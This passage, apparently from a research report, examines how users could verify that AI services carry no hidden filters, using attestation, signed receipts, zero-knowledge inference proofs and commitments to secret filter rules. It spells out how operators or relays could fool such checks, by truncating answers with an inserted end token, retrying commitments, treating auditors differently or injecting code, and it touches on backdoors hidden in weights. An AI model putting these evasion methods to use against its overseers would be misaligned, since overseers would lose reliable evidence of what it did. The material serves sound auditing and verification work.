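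The design also makes it harder to treat users differently. Requests pass through a relay, run by another company, that hides the user's internet address, and they carry a single-use credential that shows the request is legitimate without identifying the user. The equipment that distributes requests therefore can't send a particular person to a particular server. It would be difficult to weaken answers for one account, but not for a topic such as chip design, because the server has to decrypt the question to answer it.

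Apple built this system to protect privacy, and a content filter inside the logged software would break none of its guarantees. The log gives someone looking for filters a complete set of programs to search and assurance that the set is the same for everyone.

### Trust in chip makers and cloud companies

Whoever controls the signing keys could sign a false measurement. Jin and colleagues say that they trust Amazon to measure the code correctly and to protect the keys.

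This is most awkward when one company runs the whole system, as in the original Private Cloud Compute, where Apple designs the chips, writes the software, runs the data centres and certifies the servers. An outside observer monitors the checks on new hardware. Someone who suspected Apple of hiding a filter would have to rely heavily on that observer, because the log would be useless if a server reported a false measurement.

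Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* (June 2026) describes a newer version of the service that runs in Google's data centres, using Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, Apple requires attestation from at least two independent vendors, so a false statement from one isn't enough to pass. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the Google hardware in use. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) adds that Apple and Google have made the software beneath the protected machines open source, so outsiders can inspect that too. Apple said the full set of protections would arrive gradually during a summer preview. According to InfoQ (2026), the servers with Apple's own chips continue to run alongside the new ones.

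Cloud customers can get a similar separation. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced that users of Google's Confidential Space, a product for sharing sensitive data, could have Intel, instead of Google, check the evidence. Customers must still trust Intel, but it has no obvious stake in how a chatbot answers questions about viruses.

Researchers with physical access to the machines have defeated some server TEEs, and chip makers such as Intel and AMD say their products are not designed to withstand such attacks. To guard against physical attacks, Apple takes detailed images of the components before sealing each server, fits a tamper switch, and tries to ensure that a few compromised servers can't be used to target a specific person. Apple also says that its service on Google Cloud does not rely on confidential computing alone.

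The vendors' position is reasonable if the attacker is an outsider, since data centres have guards and locks. But a user worried about a hidden filter suspects the operator, which may own the data centre. The evidence is stronger when the operator rents its machines from a separate company, because the operator would then need that company's help, or a serious lapse in its security, to tamper with them.

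### Attested inference from NVIDIA, Cohere and Anthropic

By 2026 customers could buy most of the necessary parts. NVIDIA lists remote attestation as a feature of its confidential GPUs, which lets software verify that a GPU is genuine and check the platform's security state before sending it data. This is evidence about the hardware, but a genuine, secure GPU can run either a filtered or an unfiltered model, so evidence about the model and its surrounding code must come from another source.

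Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, sells a service that combines the two kinds of evidence. According to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, the hardware measures the firmware, operating system kernel, inference software and container policy, and separate evidence covers the GPU's firmware and driver. A proxy on the customer's side checks all this evidence before sending any data. On AMD processors, the proxy examines the evidence itself and sends the GPU part to NVIDIA. On Intel processors, Intel examines the evidence and issues a token that is valid for only a few minutes. The proxy then encrypts the request with a key whose secret half exists only inside the attested machine. This ties the reply to the measured software without a separate hash of every question and answer, although Cohere also attaches an attestation certificate to each response.

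Cohere states that its code is open source and reproducibly built, and it publishes the expected measurements as signed releases. For AMD machines, those releases also appear in a public log. A customer could search the code for hidden steps and confirm that the machine loaded that same code, which is most of what the component claim requires. The model weights remain uncertain because Cohere's list of measured items doesn't mention them separately. Whether swapping them would change the measurement depends on how the software loads them. Cohere also warns customers not to rely on the green shield in its app, since nothing connects that display to the machine that handled a particular request.

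Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a design in which a small trusted loader decrypts the weights and the user's data and passes them to the chips. Because not all AI chips fully supported confidential computing, the company said it would rely on its cloud providers for physical security and for the software that separates virtual machines. It called the work early research and has not promised a product. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a probability of about 70 percent that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch attested services by mid-2027, mainly to protect privacy and secure the weights.

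If Anthropic launched the system it described, users would learn fairly little about hidden filters. The loader runs any program that several engineers have reviewed and Anthropic's own build server has signed. That is a sensible defence against a rogue employee or a thief, but for an outsider it is still the arbitrary-code case, except that Anthropic has approved the code. The post also suggests that the loader might one day require a safety classifier's signature before running the model, which would prove that a known filter had run. The idea that other parties could check the trusted code and hold some of the decryption keys is more promising for users, because those parties could withhold their keys from a version they had not approved.

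The API server is a larger gap. It receives the user's prompt, turns it into tokens and handles most of the request logic. In Anthropic's design, the server is outside the loader and reads the prompt unencrypted, so it could add a line to the prompt before the loader received it. The loader would still correctly attest that it had run the approved model on the text it was given. The June measure on Fable 5 could have used prompt modification of this kind.

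## Changes made outside the attested program

The API server in Anthropic's design is a gateway, a server that passes requests and replies between users and the program running the model. Gateways check accounts, count tokens for billing and often convert requests into the format the model expects. A gateway that handles unencrypted text can also add to a prompt, cut a paragraph from a reply or return nothing.

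Some gateways belong to neither the user nor the model's developer. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes relays that programmers use to get cheaper access to models or avoid regional restrictions. A relay decrypts each message and encrypts it again for the next stage, so it can edit the text without breaking any encryption. The paper cites an earlier study of 428 such services, 9 of which injected code into replies. In the paper's own demonstration, the relay changes one part of a reply and then has the same model rewrite the surrounding text, so the result still reads like the model's own work. A relay's operator could also use this access to remove text from replies.

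Spot checks don't help much here. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a gateway can wait for a keyword or a certain number of requests before it changes anything.

### When a gateway changes a sentence

Suppose the student's question about the virus, x, reaches the enclave unchanged, and the model writes the reply r. The enclave then signs a short text containing two hashes. Phala, a company that runs an attested gateway, documents this format:

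Hash(x):Hash(r)

On the way back, the gateway deletes the sentence about how the virus attaches to the cell and sends the student the shortened reply, r′, with the original signature. The signature is still valid because the gateway hasn't altered the two signed hashes, so software that checks only the signature would report success.

The student's software must compute Hash(r′) and compare it with the second hash in the signed text to detect the edit. The two hashes differ, so she knows that someone changed the reply after the enclave signed it, but not what they changed. If the gateway had instead added a line to her question, the first hash would not have matched.

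Most software doesn't make this comparison. Phala warns that ordinary web clients don't check its attestation or its "receipts" (signed records for each reply). Customers who want those checks need special software.

Hashes can also fail to match for harmless reasons, since even an extra space changes a hash. NanoGPT, a service that sells access to many models, sends some requests through an attested gateway called RedPill. It adapts each request first, so RedPill's receipt covers the adapted request rather than the customer's original. NanoGPT also normally rebuilds any reply that it delivers whole. For some models, customers can ask for the exact reply that RedPill returned, but they then lose conveniences such as automatic retries of empty replies. Without that option, every rebuilt reply would cause a mismatch, so a customer could easily overlook one caused by a hidden edit.

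### Errors and missing evidence

A careful operator would avoid a mismatch. Its gateway could return a "server busy" error or send an unsigned answer from another machine, and in either case the student has nothing to compare. If she wants protection from hidden filters, she has to treat any response without valid evidence as possibly filtered.

That rule produces many false alarms, because evidence often goes missing for ordinary reasons. According to NanoGPT, a stream that breaks off usually has no receipt. RedPill's receipts disappeared within a day in NanoGPT's tests, and some of NanoGPT's other suppliers don't sign their replies at all. On November 19, 2026, requests for eight of NanoGPT's listed models returned a 503 (service unavailable) error while the models' enclave measurements awaited independent verification.

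Cohere's proxy sends nothing if the evidence has expired or the measured software differs from the approved version. A customer would see the same refusal whether an engineer had installed an update too early or the operator had added a filter.

A small filter could easily go unnoticed among such failures. Suppose 1 percent of a service's requests fail because of genuine errors, and its operator blocks another 0.03 percent (Anthropic's estimate of the share affected by the original Fable 5 measure) and returns the same error message. The failure rate rises only to 1.03 percent, and about 3 percent of the errors are hidden blocks. A single error is therefore weak evidence of filtering. But if the virus question fails ten times in a row while a recipe request of the same length succeeds each time, an outage is an unlikely explanation.

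Operators can make blocks easier to distinguish from other errors by labelling them. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that a request flagged as suspicious may return an error with the code "cyber_policy", sometimes partway through a streamed answer. A developer who sees that code can tell that OpenAI blocked the request, but an error without it could still be a block.

### Signed receipts for declared changes

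*AEX* (Guan, March 2026) proposes a way to make changes along this path visible. AEX, short for Attestation Extension, adds a signed object to the replies of existing APIs and leaves the rest of each reply unchanged.

The user's software first commits to the request. It puts the request into a standard form, so that spacing and field order don't matter, and hashes it, preferably with a fresh random number. The user can choose to cover the whole request, everything except certain fields, or only certain fields. With the last option, the commitment also records which of the chosen fields were absent. If the user chooses the field for maximum answer length but leaves it out of the request, a gateway can't add a limit without causing a mismatch.

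Chatbots usually send an answer in pieces, so AEX links the pieces in a hash chain. The chain starts from the request commitment. If C₁, C₂ and so on are the pieces, each step works roughly like this:

Hᵢ = Hash(i, Cᵢ)

chainᵢ = Hash(chainᵢ₋₁, Hᵢ)

The signer signs the last value of the chain. If a gateway removes the third piece, or swaps it with the fourth, every later value changes and the final check fails. If the gateway cuts off the end, the final signature never arrives. The signer can also sign checkpoints, so that if the stream stops early, the student's software can confirm that the pieces up to the last signed checkpoint were genuine. The software still couldn't determine whether a filter or a bad connection stopped the stream.

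Many gateways have good reasons to change text, for example to add a standard instruction or remove a phone number. In AEX, a gateway that rewrites a request signs a receipt containing commitments to the request as it arrived and as it left, and a name for the policy it applied. The next receipt must start from the commitment that ended the previous one. A similar chain of receipts links the model's original answer to the one the user receives. If someone makes an undeclared edit between two signers, the chain breaks.

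The receipts show only what the signers declare. If the provider weakens an answer before signing it, every later hash will still match. Guan states that AEX does not prove the absence of hidden prompts, retrieval or policy systems.

When a change is declared, the student sees who made it, the policy's name and the hashes, but she may never see the earlier text. A receipt for "redaction" looks the same whether the gateway removed a phone number or two paragraphs about viruses. Guan acknowledges that AEX doesn't show that a change was reasonable or no larger than necessary.

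AEX is more useful against a dishonest operator if a TEE does the signing, an arrangement Guan also suggests. People can then read the signing program to see what it does to an answer before it signs. The signature links that program to the text on the student's screen, and the receipts identify any declared changes in between.

AEX also has a "required" flag. If a user sets it, a service that can't supply the evidence should return an error instead of an ordinary unsigned answer. This prevents an honest service from silently dropping the evidence, but a dishonest gateway could remove the flag because the request commitment doesn't cover it. The student's software therefore has to reject unsigned answers itself.

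Luo and colleagues include such a rule in their scheme, which counts a missing signature as a failure on a route where the user's software expects one. But the scheme signs only the parts of a reply that a software agent acts on, such as commands. This makes sense for a programmer worried about injected code, but it would miss the sentence deleted from the student's answer.

So far Guan has tested AEX only on one computer, with a simulated model. All 100 timed runs passed, and the check typically took between 0.5 and 1.5 milliseconds, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. But providers would have to adopt AEX, and an operator hiding an output filter has little reason to do so.

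### Different service for different users

An operator might run attested machines for auditors and add a filter on the machines that serve everyone else. An auditor could then accurately report every answer she received and still mislead readers about the answers other users get.

The operator might be able to hide the filter from auditors without knowing who they are. AEX supplies evidence only when a request includes the AEX field, so the operator could send every request without that field to the filtered machines. A user who asks for evidence and checks each answer would still get the attested machines, but people who rely on someone else's audit and don't ask for evidence themselves would get the filtered ones. To close this gap, evidence would have to come with every answer by default.

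Companies already treat accounts differently, and often disclose it. In OpenAI's API, the behaviour of its specialist cybersecurity models depends on which organisation and project OpenAI has approved. Vetted security professionals also get fewer refusals from OpenAI's classifiers, and according to its help pages, extra checks can depend on an account's recent activity. These are reasonable ways to serve people who defend computer networks, but a vetted researcher who measured refusals from her own account would underestimate how often the service refuses the public.

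Companies can introduce such measures before they notify users. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes how the company rerouted some requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2, mostly based on account-level checks. When OpenAI wrote the page, only the latest alpha version of its command-line tool displayed a notice, and the company expected to add notices to its other products within days. Request logs did show which model had answered.

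### Encryption, anonymity and independent software

Encrypting requests to the attested program greatly limits what a gateway can do. In AEGIS, a system Xie and colleagues built, the user's software checks an enclave inside the gateway and then encrypts the request so that only the enclave can read it. The part of the gateway that handles accounts and billing runs outside the enclave. It can make a request fail or cut off a stream, but it can't make the user's software accept an altered reply or treat a shortened one as complete. It also can't single out questions about viruses to block, because it can't read the requests.

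An intermediary that relays encrypted requests to a model provider still sees the customer's account, the length and timing of messages, and the number of tokens, so it could treat customers differently. It also chooses which of its own accounts with the provider to use for each request, which could affect the answer if the provider treats those accounts differently. AEGIS assumes that the provider is honest. Its enclave passes the request to an ordinary API, where the provider can filter as it likes. To guard against the provider, the encryption has to extend to an enclave that runs the model, as in Apple's and Cohere's services.

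Apple's relay and credentials help make requests anonymous, which limits discrimination by customer. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) examined the software on Apple's devices and found that each single-use token comes with an extra value. This value can link the token to a longer-lived one on the device and so reveal which requests belong together. Apple reduces the risk by giving all the pieces needed to make this link only to the server that processes the request.

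What people write can also identify them. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) compared anonymous conversations with earlier ones whose authors were known. The method was set to wrongly match no more than 10 percent of people who weren't in the earlier data. It correctly identified at least one conversation for 50 to 75 percent of about 30 programmers, and for up to 10 percent of users in a general chat collection. Tools that rewrite prompts to disguise who wrote them made almost no difference.

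The group of programmers was small, but the result suggests that an operator who could read the prompts might recognise many engineers at a rival company without seeing their names. Anonymity therefore works better when the prompts are also encrypted to an enclave whose public code does not identify users. That code could still filter by topic, as could the code in Apple's service.

All of these checks run on the user's side, often using software that the operator supplies. Cohere provides its own proxy, for example, and Apple writes the software that checks its servers. An operator willing to hide a filter could also supply software that approves everything. Dittmar and colleagues had to reverse-engineer Apple's software to see whether it followed the published protocol, partly because outsiders couldn't reproduce Apple's builds.

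Using checking software written by another party removes this conflict of interest, but someone still has to inspect the operator's program, which is easier if the program is short. The part of AEGIS that users must trust has 851 lines. In a small trial, Xie and colleagues planted ten violations of its security rules and asked two coding agents to find them. One found all ten and the other eight. This is encouraging, but a determined operator would probably hide a filter more carefully. The operator could also refuse to serve software it didn't write, and the student would see only another error.

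## Zero-knowledge proofs that a committed model produced the answer

Attestation and signed receipts both depend on trusting whoever holds the signing keys. A zero-knowledge proof that the committed weights produced an answer removes that dependence, and anyone can check it later. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the statement as

y = F(W, x, r)

Here x is the student's question about the virus, y is the answer she received, W is the model's weights, and r is the random seed that determines which token the model picks at each step. F is the full calculation from question to answer. Because the commitment fixes W in advance, the operator can't search for other weights that give the answer it wants.

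Whether such a proof rules out a hidden filter depends on how much of the served system F includes.

### From commitment to check

The operator first commits to the weights. It hashes them in blocks, combines the hashes in pairs until one remains, as Duddu and He do for a batch of answers, and publishes that hash. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) uses this kind of commitment. The commitment designed in *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) also fixes the number formats, the hidden system prompt, the rule for picking tokens and the secret key that supplies the randomness.

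When the student's question arrives, the operator runs the model, records the intermediate results, and also commits to that record. For a text of 16,384 tokens and a model with 32 billion weights, Solberg's record contains about 600 billion numbers. In NanoZK, the operator commits to the activations that leave each layer, and the proof for the next layer has to start from those same values. If the operator added a steering vector between two layers, the second layer's input would no longer match the first layer's committed output.

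The operator then has to produce the proof. Much of a language model's work consists of long sums of products, which both DeepProve and Sable check with a method called sum-check. Suppose the operator claims that 2a + 3b + ab, added up over all four ways of setting a and b to 0 or 1, comes to 11. The student could work out four terms herself, but a model's sums have billions. So the operator sends her a shorter formula, 5a + 3, which adds up the terms for both values of b and leaves a unset. She sets a to 0 and then 1, gets 3 and 8, and confirms that they add up to 11.

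She picks a random number for a, say 7, which makes 5a + 3 equal 38. The operator has to justify that number, so it sends the original expression with a set to 7, which is 14 + 10b. This gives 14 for b = 0 and 24 for b = 1, which add up to 38. She then picks 5 for b, which makes 14 + 10b equal 64, and compares this with the original expression at a = 7 and b = 5, which is 14 + 15 + 35 = 64.

An operator who falsely claimed a total of 12 would have to start by sending a false formula. The false and correct formulas describe different straight lines, which meet in at most one point, so a random number almost certainly leaves the operator with another false claim to defend in the next round. This continues until the last comparison fails. Each round removes one variable, so thirty rounds are enough for a sum of a billion terms. In a real proof, the student makes the last comparison using a value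 that the operator proves is consistent with its commitments.

Some functions, such as exponentials, don't reduce to sums of products. The operator handles these with a fixed table of inputs and outputs, and proves that every pair in its record appears in the table. NanoZK's tables have 65,536 entries each.

In practice, the operator calculates the "random" numbers itself by hashing the commitments it has made so far, so the student doesn't exchange messages with it. The operator can't choose the result, but it can change a commitment slightly and try again. Wang puts the chance that a false proof passes at about 3 in 10³⁷ when the proof covers the whole calculation, so retrying is hopeless. Retries can make a false proof much more likely to pass if the proof checks only a sample of the calculation.

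To keep the weights secret, the operator also mixes random masks into the values it reveals, but Sable has no such masks. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so the current system suits models whose weights are already public.

Checking the proof is comparatively easy for the student. According to Lagrange, the company behind DeepProve, a check requires the model's input and output, its commitment and a set of verification keys.

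### Whole numbers and floating-point numbers

Proof systems add and multiply whole numbers, with results that wrap around at a large prime. Language models normally run on floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and round off the rest. This rounding can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, for example, adding 4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, because each sum rounds back down, but adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

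On a busy server, that order depends on the software and how many other requests the chip is handling. Solberg points out that floating-point inference is therefore not a fixed function of its inputs, and that one changed token changes every later one. An operator could in principle prove every rounding step, but Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026) found in *Bits Under ZK-LLM* that simulating floating-point arithmetic could make proving more than 1,200 times slower.

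Most systems therefore prove an integer version of the model, which is somewhat less accurate. In Solberg's tests on a collection of Wikipedia articles, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B gave the same most likely next token as the ordinary model at 86.3 percent of positions. The loss on whole tasks was smaller, with integer versions of two Qwen3 models scoring within two points of the originals on a general knowledge test and a mathematics test. Yoon and colleagues tested nine models and found that coarse activations reduce accuracy more than coarse weights do, and that the lookup tables can reduce it the most.

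An operator that uses such proofs has to serve the integer model to its users. If it serves the ordinary model but generates proofs for the integer one, the two will soon produce different tokens, and even an honest operator will have no valid proof for the answer it sent. The student couldn't tell this failure from a hidden edit.

Song tries to avoid the problem by proving things about the floating-point calculation that the server actually ran. The system records the inputs and outputs of each piece of the calculation, recomputes selected pieces inside the proof, and accepts an output if it lies within an error bound derived from the hardware's rounding rules. Each check starts from the recorded inputs, so errors can't build up from one piece to the next. In Song's tests on two small models, all 392,928 honest pieces passed. But under one of PyTorch's default settings, 2,268 of 3,024 results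 from certain steps in one model exceeded the bound, by up to 31 times. Song therefore requires a different setting, which slowed the server by 1 to 3 percent in a later test.

### DeepProve, NanoZK and FlashProve-Next

The three systems differ in how much of the computation they prove. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves every token of an answer from an integer model. DeepProve combines sum-check with lookup tables, according to *Proof-of-Machine-Learning-Inference* (2026), which used it with the smallest GPT-2. NanoZK also proves every layer, but its chain of proofs ends at the output layer, which scores the possible next tokens. The chain does not cover the choice among those tokens, so an operator could make some words less likely at that point. FlashProve-Next covers the choice of tokens but checks only random samples.

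| System and model | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve, GPT-2 | About 174 tokens a minute | — | 1 to 3.7 s | Measured |
| DeepProve, Gemma 3 | About 86 tokens a minute | — | 1 to 3.7 s | Measured |
| NanoZK, one layer of width 128 | 94 s | 5.7 KB | 1.7 s for the attention part | Measured |
| NanoZK, 12-layer GPT-2 Small | About 14 min, or 2 min on 12 GPUs | About 83 KB | About 6 min, or 30 s on 12 threads | Projected |
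| FlashProve-Next, Qwen3-0.6B, 315 samples | 3,878 s | 150 MB | 12 s | Measured by its author |
| FlashProve-Next, Qwen3-0.6B, 153 samples | 570 s | 8 MB | 10.8 s | Measured by its author |
| FlashProve-Next, Qwen3-4B, 6 samples | 273 s | 8 MB | 7.2 s | Measured by its author, test setting |

All of these models are tiny by current standards. GPT-2 Small, from 2019, has 124 million weights. At DeepProve's speed, proving a 100-token answer from GPT-2 takes about 35 seconds. Spreading the work over several machines raises the speed to 1,855 tokens a minute. Wang didn't measure a complete GPT-2 proof. A full layer at twice the width in the table's measured row needed more than the test computer's 64 GB of memory.

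The figures in FlashProve-Next, a single-author preprint, are Song's own. The slower proof in the table covered 152 tokens, of which only ten were visible to the user and the rest were the prompts and the model's hidden reasoning. The model processed them in 3.84 seconds, but the proof took over an hour. The later version is faster partly because it ran on a better GPU and took fewer samples. Song hasn't yet completed the argument that this version keeps the weights secret. Proving an answer with it still takes about 103 times as long as generating the answer, so Song suggests proving at most 1 percent of answers. The run with 4 billion weights shows that the software can handle a model of that size, but it used only six samples, which give little protection against cheating.

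Other systems handle larger models, but with tradeoffs. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) tested an earlier system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion weights, where proving took 388 seconds and checking took 2.4 seconds. Sable proves 4,096 tokens for a 32-billion-weight model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for about 6 cents, but it does not hide the weights.

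Anthropic's system, FlashProve, is separate from Song's despite its name. As Solberg describes it, FlashProve handles a model with 400 billion weights, keeps the weights secret, and checks a single token by default. It doesn't check the random choice of tokens, and a reply that someone has cut short still verifies as a shorter reply. For example, the proof would still be valid if the student's answer stopped just before the sentence about how the virus attaches to the cell.

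### Replaced answers, hidden prompts and classifiers

FlashProve-Next is the most useful of these designs for testing hidden filters, because Song designed it for a commercial service that keeps its weights and prompt secret. The statement to be proved includes the prompt, the hidden reasoning and the choice of every token.

Suppose the operator discards the model's answer about the virus and sends a canned refusal. Each token of the reply must be one the committed model could have picked, given the preceding text and the committed randomness. The refusal has tokens that break this rule, and if at least half do, the operator has practically no chance of proving that the committed model produced it, even with 2⁶⁴ attempts.

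A fallback to another model fails as well, because that model's results don't match the committed weights. Song tried 13 attacks on a complete proof, including altered weights, a coarser copy of the model, a changed system prompt and a changed reply. The checker rejected all of them and accepted the honest proof. Song chose the attacks, so the test gives little evidence about others that a determined operator might think of.

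Detection is less certain for steering. A steering vector would push the affected pieces of the calculation outside their error bounds, but steering one layer affects only a small part of the work. Song's formal guarantee begins when half of the work, measured by the amount of computation, is wrong. Below that level, detection depends on whether a random check lands on an affected piece.

A restriction in the system prompt passes every check. If the prompt includes an instruction to answer questions about viruses vaguely, running the model correctly produces a vague answer. The operator commits to the prompt and pads it to a fixed length, so the student learns neither its wording nor its true length. As with the committed prompts in Duddu and He's design, she can confirm only that the prompt is unchanged and the same for everyone. Here she does this by comparing the model's public identifier,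 which changes with the prompt.

The proof does not cover classifiers. Song leaves text from other models, including external classifiers, out of the first version and suggests covering them later with separate commitments. For now, the service may return an empty reply with a public code stating that a classifier blocked the request before the main model ran. The student would then know that she had been blocked, but nothing proves that a classifier blocked the request or that it ran before the model. An operator could let the model answer, discard an answer it disliked, and send the code instead.

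### Small edits and repeated attempts

Song lists small changes to the answer among the things FlashProve-Next does not protect against. The sample counts show how easily such changes can go undetected.

The proof with 315 samples draws 105 from each of three pools: the calculations on the input, the calculations on the generated text, and the choices of tokens. Suppose the answer has 1,000 tokens and the operator replaces 20 of them. It then runs the committed model over the edited text and records that run. The calculations in this record are all genuine, so the first two pools contain nothing wrong. Only the 105 draws from the token choices can catch the edit. Each draw has a 98 percent chance of missing it, so the edit escapes with probability

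0.98¹⁰⁵ ≈ 0.12

That is 12 percent, so an operator that can keep trying needs about eight attempts on average. Each attempt takes little compute, because a hash decides which tokens the proof will check. The operator can add a new random number to its commitment, see which 105 positions the hash picks, and start the compute-heavy part of the proof only when all of them are harmless. *Seal, Then Sample* (Song, 2026) reports that a search of this kind took 12.5 milliseconds for a similar sampling system.

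An outside random seed prevents these attempts. When the answer is complete, the service sends the user or an auditor a hash that fixes the response, and the recipient stores it. Somebody independent of the operator then releases an unpredictable number that decides which positions the proof checks. If they include an edited token, the operator can't change its commitment and try again, because the checker compares the final proof with both the stored hash and the outside number. The protection works only if the recipient stores the hash before the number is released, since an operator that knew the number in advance could search as before.

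The version with an outside seed draws only 51 samples from each pool, so it is more likely to miss a single small edit. The table shows the chance that an edit escapes detection in one attempt, calculated from Song's sample counts.

| What the operator changes | Share of tokens that break the rule | Escapes 105 draws | Escapes 51 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends the answer early, after 300 tokens | 0.33% | 70% | 84% |
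| Replaces 20 tokens in 1,000 | 2% | 12% | 36% |
| Forces 4 tokens of a 40-token refusal | 10% | 0.0016% | 0.46% |
| Replaces half of the answer | 50% | Practically never | Practically never |

The first row is the most worrying for the student. A model ends its answer by generating a special end token, which the proof treats like any other token. An operator could insert an end token just before the sentence about how the virus attaches to the cell. Everything the student received would be genuine except for that one invisible token, and the proof would usually pass.

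A few inserted words can also affect much of the answer, because the model continues from the text already there. If the operator opens the answer with "I can only give a brief overview", the model will probably go on to give one, and every later token will follow the rule. The third row applies the same idea to a canned refusal, since the model would probably produce many of the remaining words on its own once the refusal has begun. If only four of 40 tokens break the rule, the operator needs about 64,000 attempts, which is feasible at a few milliseconds each. With the outside seed, the operator gets one attempt, which fails more than 99 percent of the time.

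Hidden reasoning makes small edits to the visible answer harder to catch. The tokens to check are drawn from the reasoning and the answer together, so the more a model reasons, the less likely the sample is to include an edited word.

More samples would help. In Song's table of settings, lowering the threshold for token choices from one half to one tenth raises the number of draws in the outside-seed version from 51 to 336. The edit of 20 tokens in 1,000 would then escape detection about once in 900 attempts, but the single end token would still escape about a third of the time. Catching that single token reliably requires checking every token, as Sable does.

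An operator that edits answers regularly is easier to catch than one that edits a single answer. If it makes the 2 percent edit in ten answers, and users check a proof with an outside seed for each, all ten proofs pass only about once in 30,000 times. But if the operator proves only 1 percent of its answers, as Song suggests, it would edit roughly 155 answers on average before a proof failed. This assumes the operator can't predict which answers it will have to prove.

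An operator facing a failed check might withhold the proof and blame a broken server. Song's rules try to prevent this excuse by forbidding a service to fail individual requests. It must instead declare a public outage that covers all its users for a stated period, so a proof missing at any other time is a reason for suspicion.

The operator can also filter without editing anything. In FlashProve-Next, the randomness behind the token choices depends partly on a number the server draws for each request. Song acknowledges that an operator could try several of these numbers. It could generate ten honest answers to the student's question, send her the vaguest, and prove that one without breaking any rule. The outside seed doesn't prevent this because it affects only which tokens the proof checks, not how the model picks them. Sable addresses the problem by deriving the sampling seed from a number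 the user supplies, but in its present form it suits only open models, whose weights anyone with enough hardware could download and run without the operator.

### What the weights were trained to do

Even a proof that covered every token, the stopping rule and a seed chosen by the user would establish only which weights produced the answer. The limit on AI research in Claude Fable 5.2 appears to be in the weights. If so, Anthropic could commit to those weights and attach a valid proof to every limited answer.

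Wang says explicitly that NanoZK does not verify training. Song likewise excludes backdoors, which are behaviours trained into a model that appear only on certain inputs. This is reasonable, because a proof that verifies the model's arithmetic can't show what any weight is for.

The commitment doesn't describe the model either. Anyone can recompute an open model's hash from the public files and confirm that it belongs to the named release, but users of a closed model have to trust the operator that the hash matches the advertised model. Song cites an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which an operator commits to weights that are largely zeros or simple patterns. The model appears large but does very little computation, and a proof that the answer came from the committed weights is still valid.

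The proofs are therefore good evidence for one part of the component claim, that nobody swapped or altered the model between the commitment and the answer. They do not settle the behaviour and origin claims, because a refusal caused by a filter trained into the weights would have the same kind of valid proof as one from ordinary safety training.

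## Proving facts about a filter whose rules stay secret

An operator can disclose that it runs a filter but keep the rules secret, mainly because people who knew the rules could evade them. A competitor could also copy a classifier that rarely blocks innocent questions, which takes many labelled examples to build. A list of blocked phrases about explosives might even help someone make them.

Users object that secrecy protects bad rules as well as good ones. When a service blocks the student's question about the virus, she can't tell whether the rule also applies to her professor, whether it is far too broad, or whether the operator wrote it after reading her question. Cryptography can settle some of these doubts without revealing the rules.

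### Rules fixed in advance

Joshua Kroll and colleagues set out one answer in 2017 in a law review article, *Accountable Algorithms*, which deals with automated decisions in general. The decision-maker publishes a commitment to its policy before it sees any cases. With each decision, it supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the committed policy, applied to that person's data, gives that result. For a filter with secret rules R, the statement would be

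v = R(x, y)

where x is the question, y is the model's draft answer and v is the verdict. The student and her professor check their proofs against the same commitment. If both pass, the same rules produced both verdicts, and those rules existed before either of them asked anything.

If R can read the account name, it might contain a line that blocks one company's engineers, and the operator could still truthfully prove that it applied R to every customer. The proof therefore has to specify what R may read. If R reads only the question and the draft, two customers with the same question and draft must get the same verdict. If the filter makes random choices, the operator must also commit to a source of randomness, or it could pass off a deliberate block as chance.

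Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replied to Kroll and colleagues that technical tools alone can't prevent discriminatory outcomes, because bias often comes from broader social processes rather than the code. The objection applies to filters too. An operator could commit to a rule that blocks every question about viruses, apply it consistently, and prove every verdict. The proofs would rule out favouritism and invented rules, but the filter would still block the student's question about her virus.

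Other researchers have applied similar methods to government secrets. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* describes a system for court-ordered surveillance in which judges, police and companies publish commitments to their actions and prove in zero knowledge that they behaved consistently. They also jointly compute overall statistics without showing each other their records. A filter's operator could similarly publish a proven monthly count of blocked answers. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (2017) covers the case where both the records and the rules are secret, and its protocol prevents anyone from back-dating a record. A filter operator's commitments would need the same protection, because they are useful only if outsiders can be sure when they were made.

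### Showing that a phrase is not on a secret list

A user may care less about consistency than about one particular item. The same concern arises when services scan private photos. Many services look for known child abuse images by comparing photos on their servers with a list of hashes, but end-to-end encryption stops them from seeing the photos. Private hash matching is a cryptographic method that still lets a service match users' content against the list. Users who can't see the list might reasonably worry that somebody will add other pictures to it. Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, studied how the public could verify such a system. The accompanying code, CITP's *public-verification* (2021), implements accountability mechanisms for a matching system that Apple designed.

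For a secret list of blocked phrases, a sorted hash tree can show that a given phrase is absent. To keep the numbers short, imagine that hashes run only from 0 to 999. The operator hashes its eight phrases and sorts the results:

41, 187, 302, 466, 518, 733, 850, 962

It then combines these entries in pairs until one hash, the root, remains, and publishes the root. The student wants to know whether "viral entry" is on the list. The phrase hashes to 590, which would belong between 518 and 733. The operator sends her those two entries, the combined hash of the first four entries (P), and the combined hash of the last two (Q). She computes

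Hash(P, Hash(Hash(518, 733), Q))

and compares the result with the published root. If they match, 518 and 733 are the fifth and sixth entries. Nothing can come between them in a sorted list, so "viral entry" isn't on it. For a list of a million phrases, the proof needs at most about 40 hashes, or 1.3 KB.

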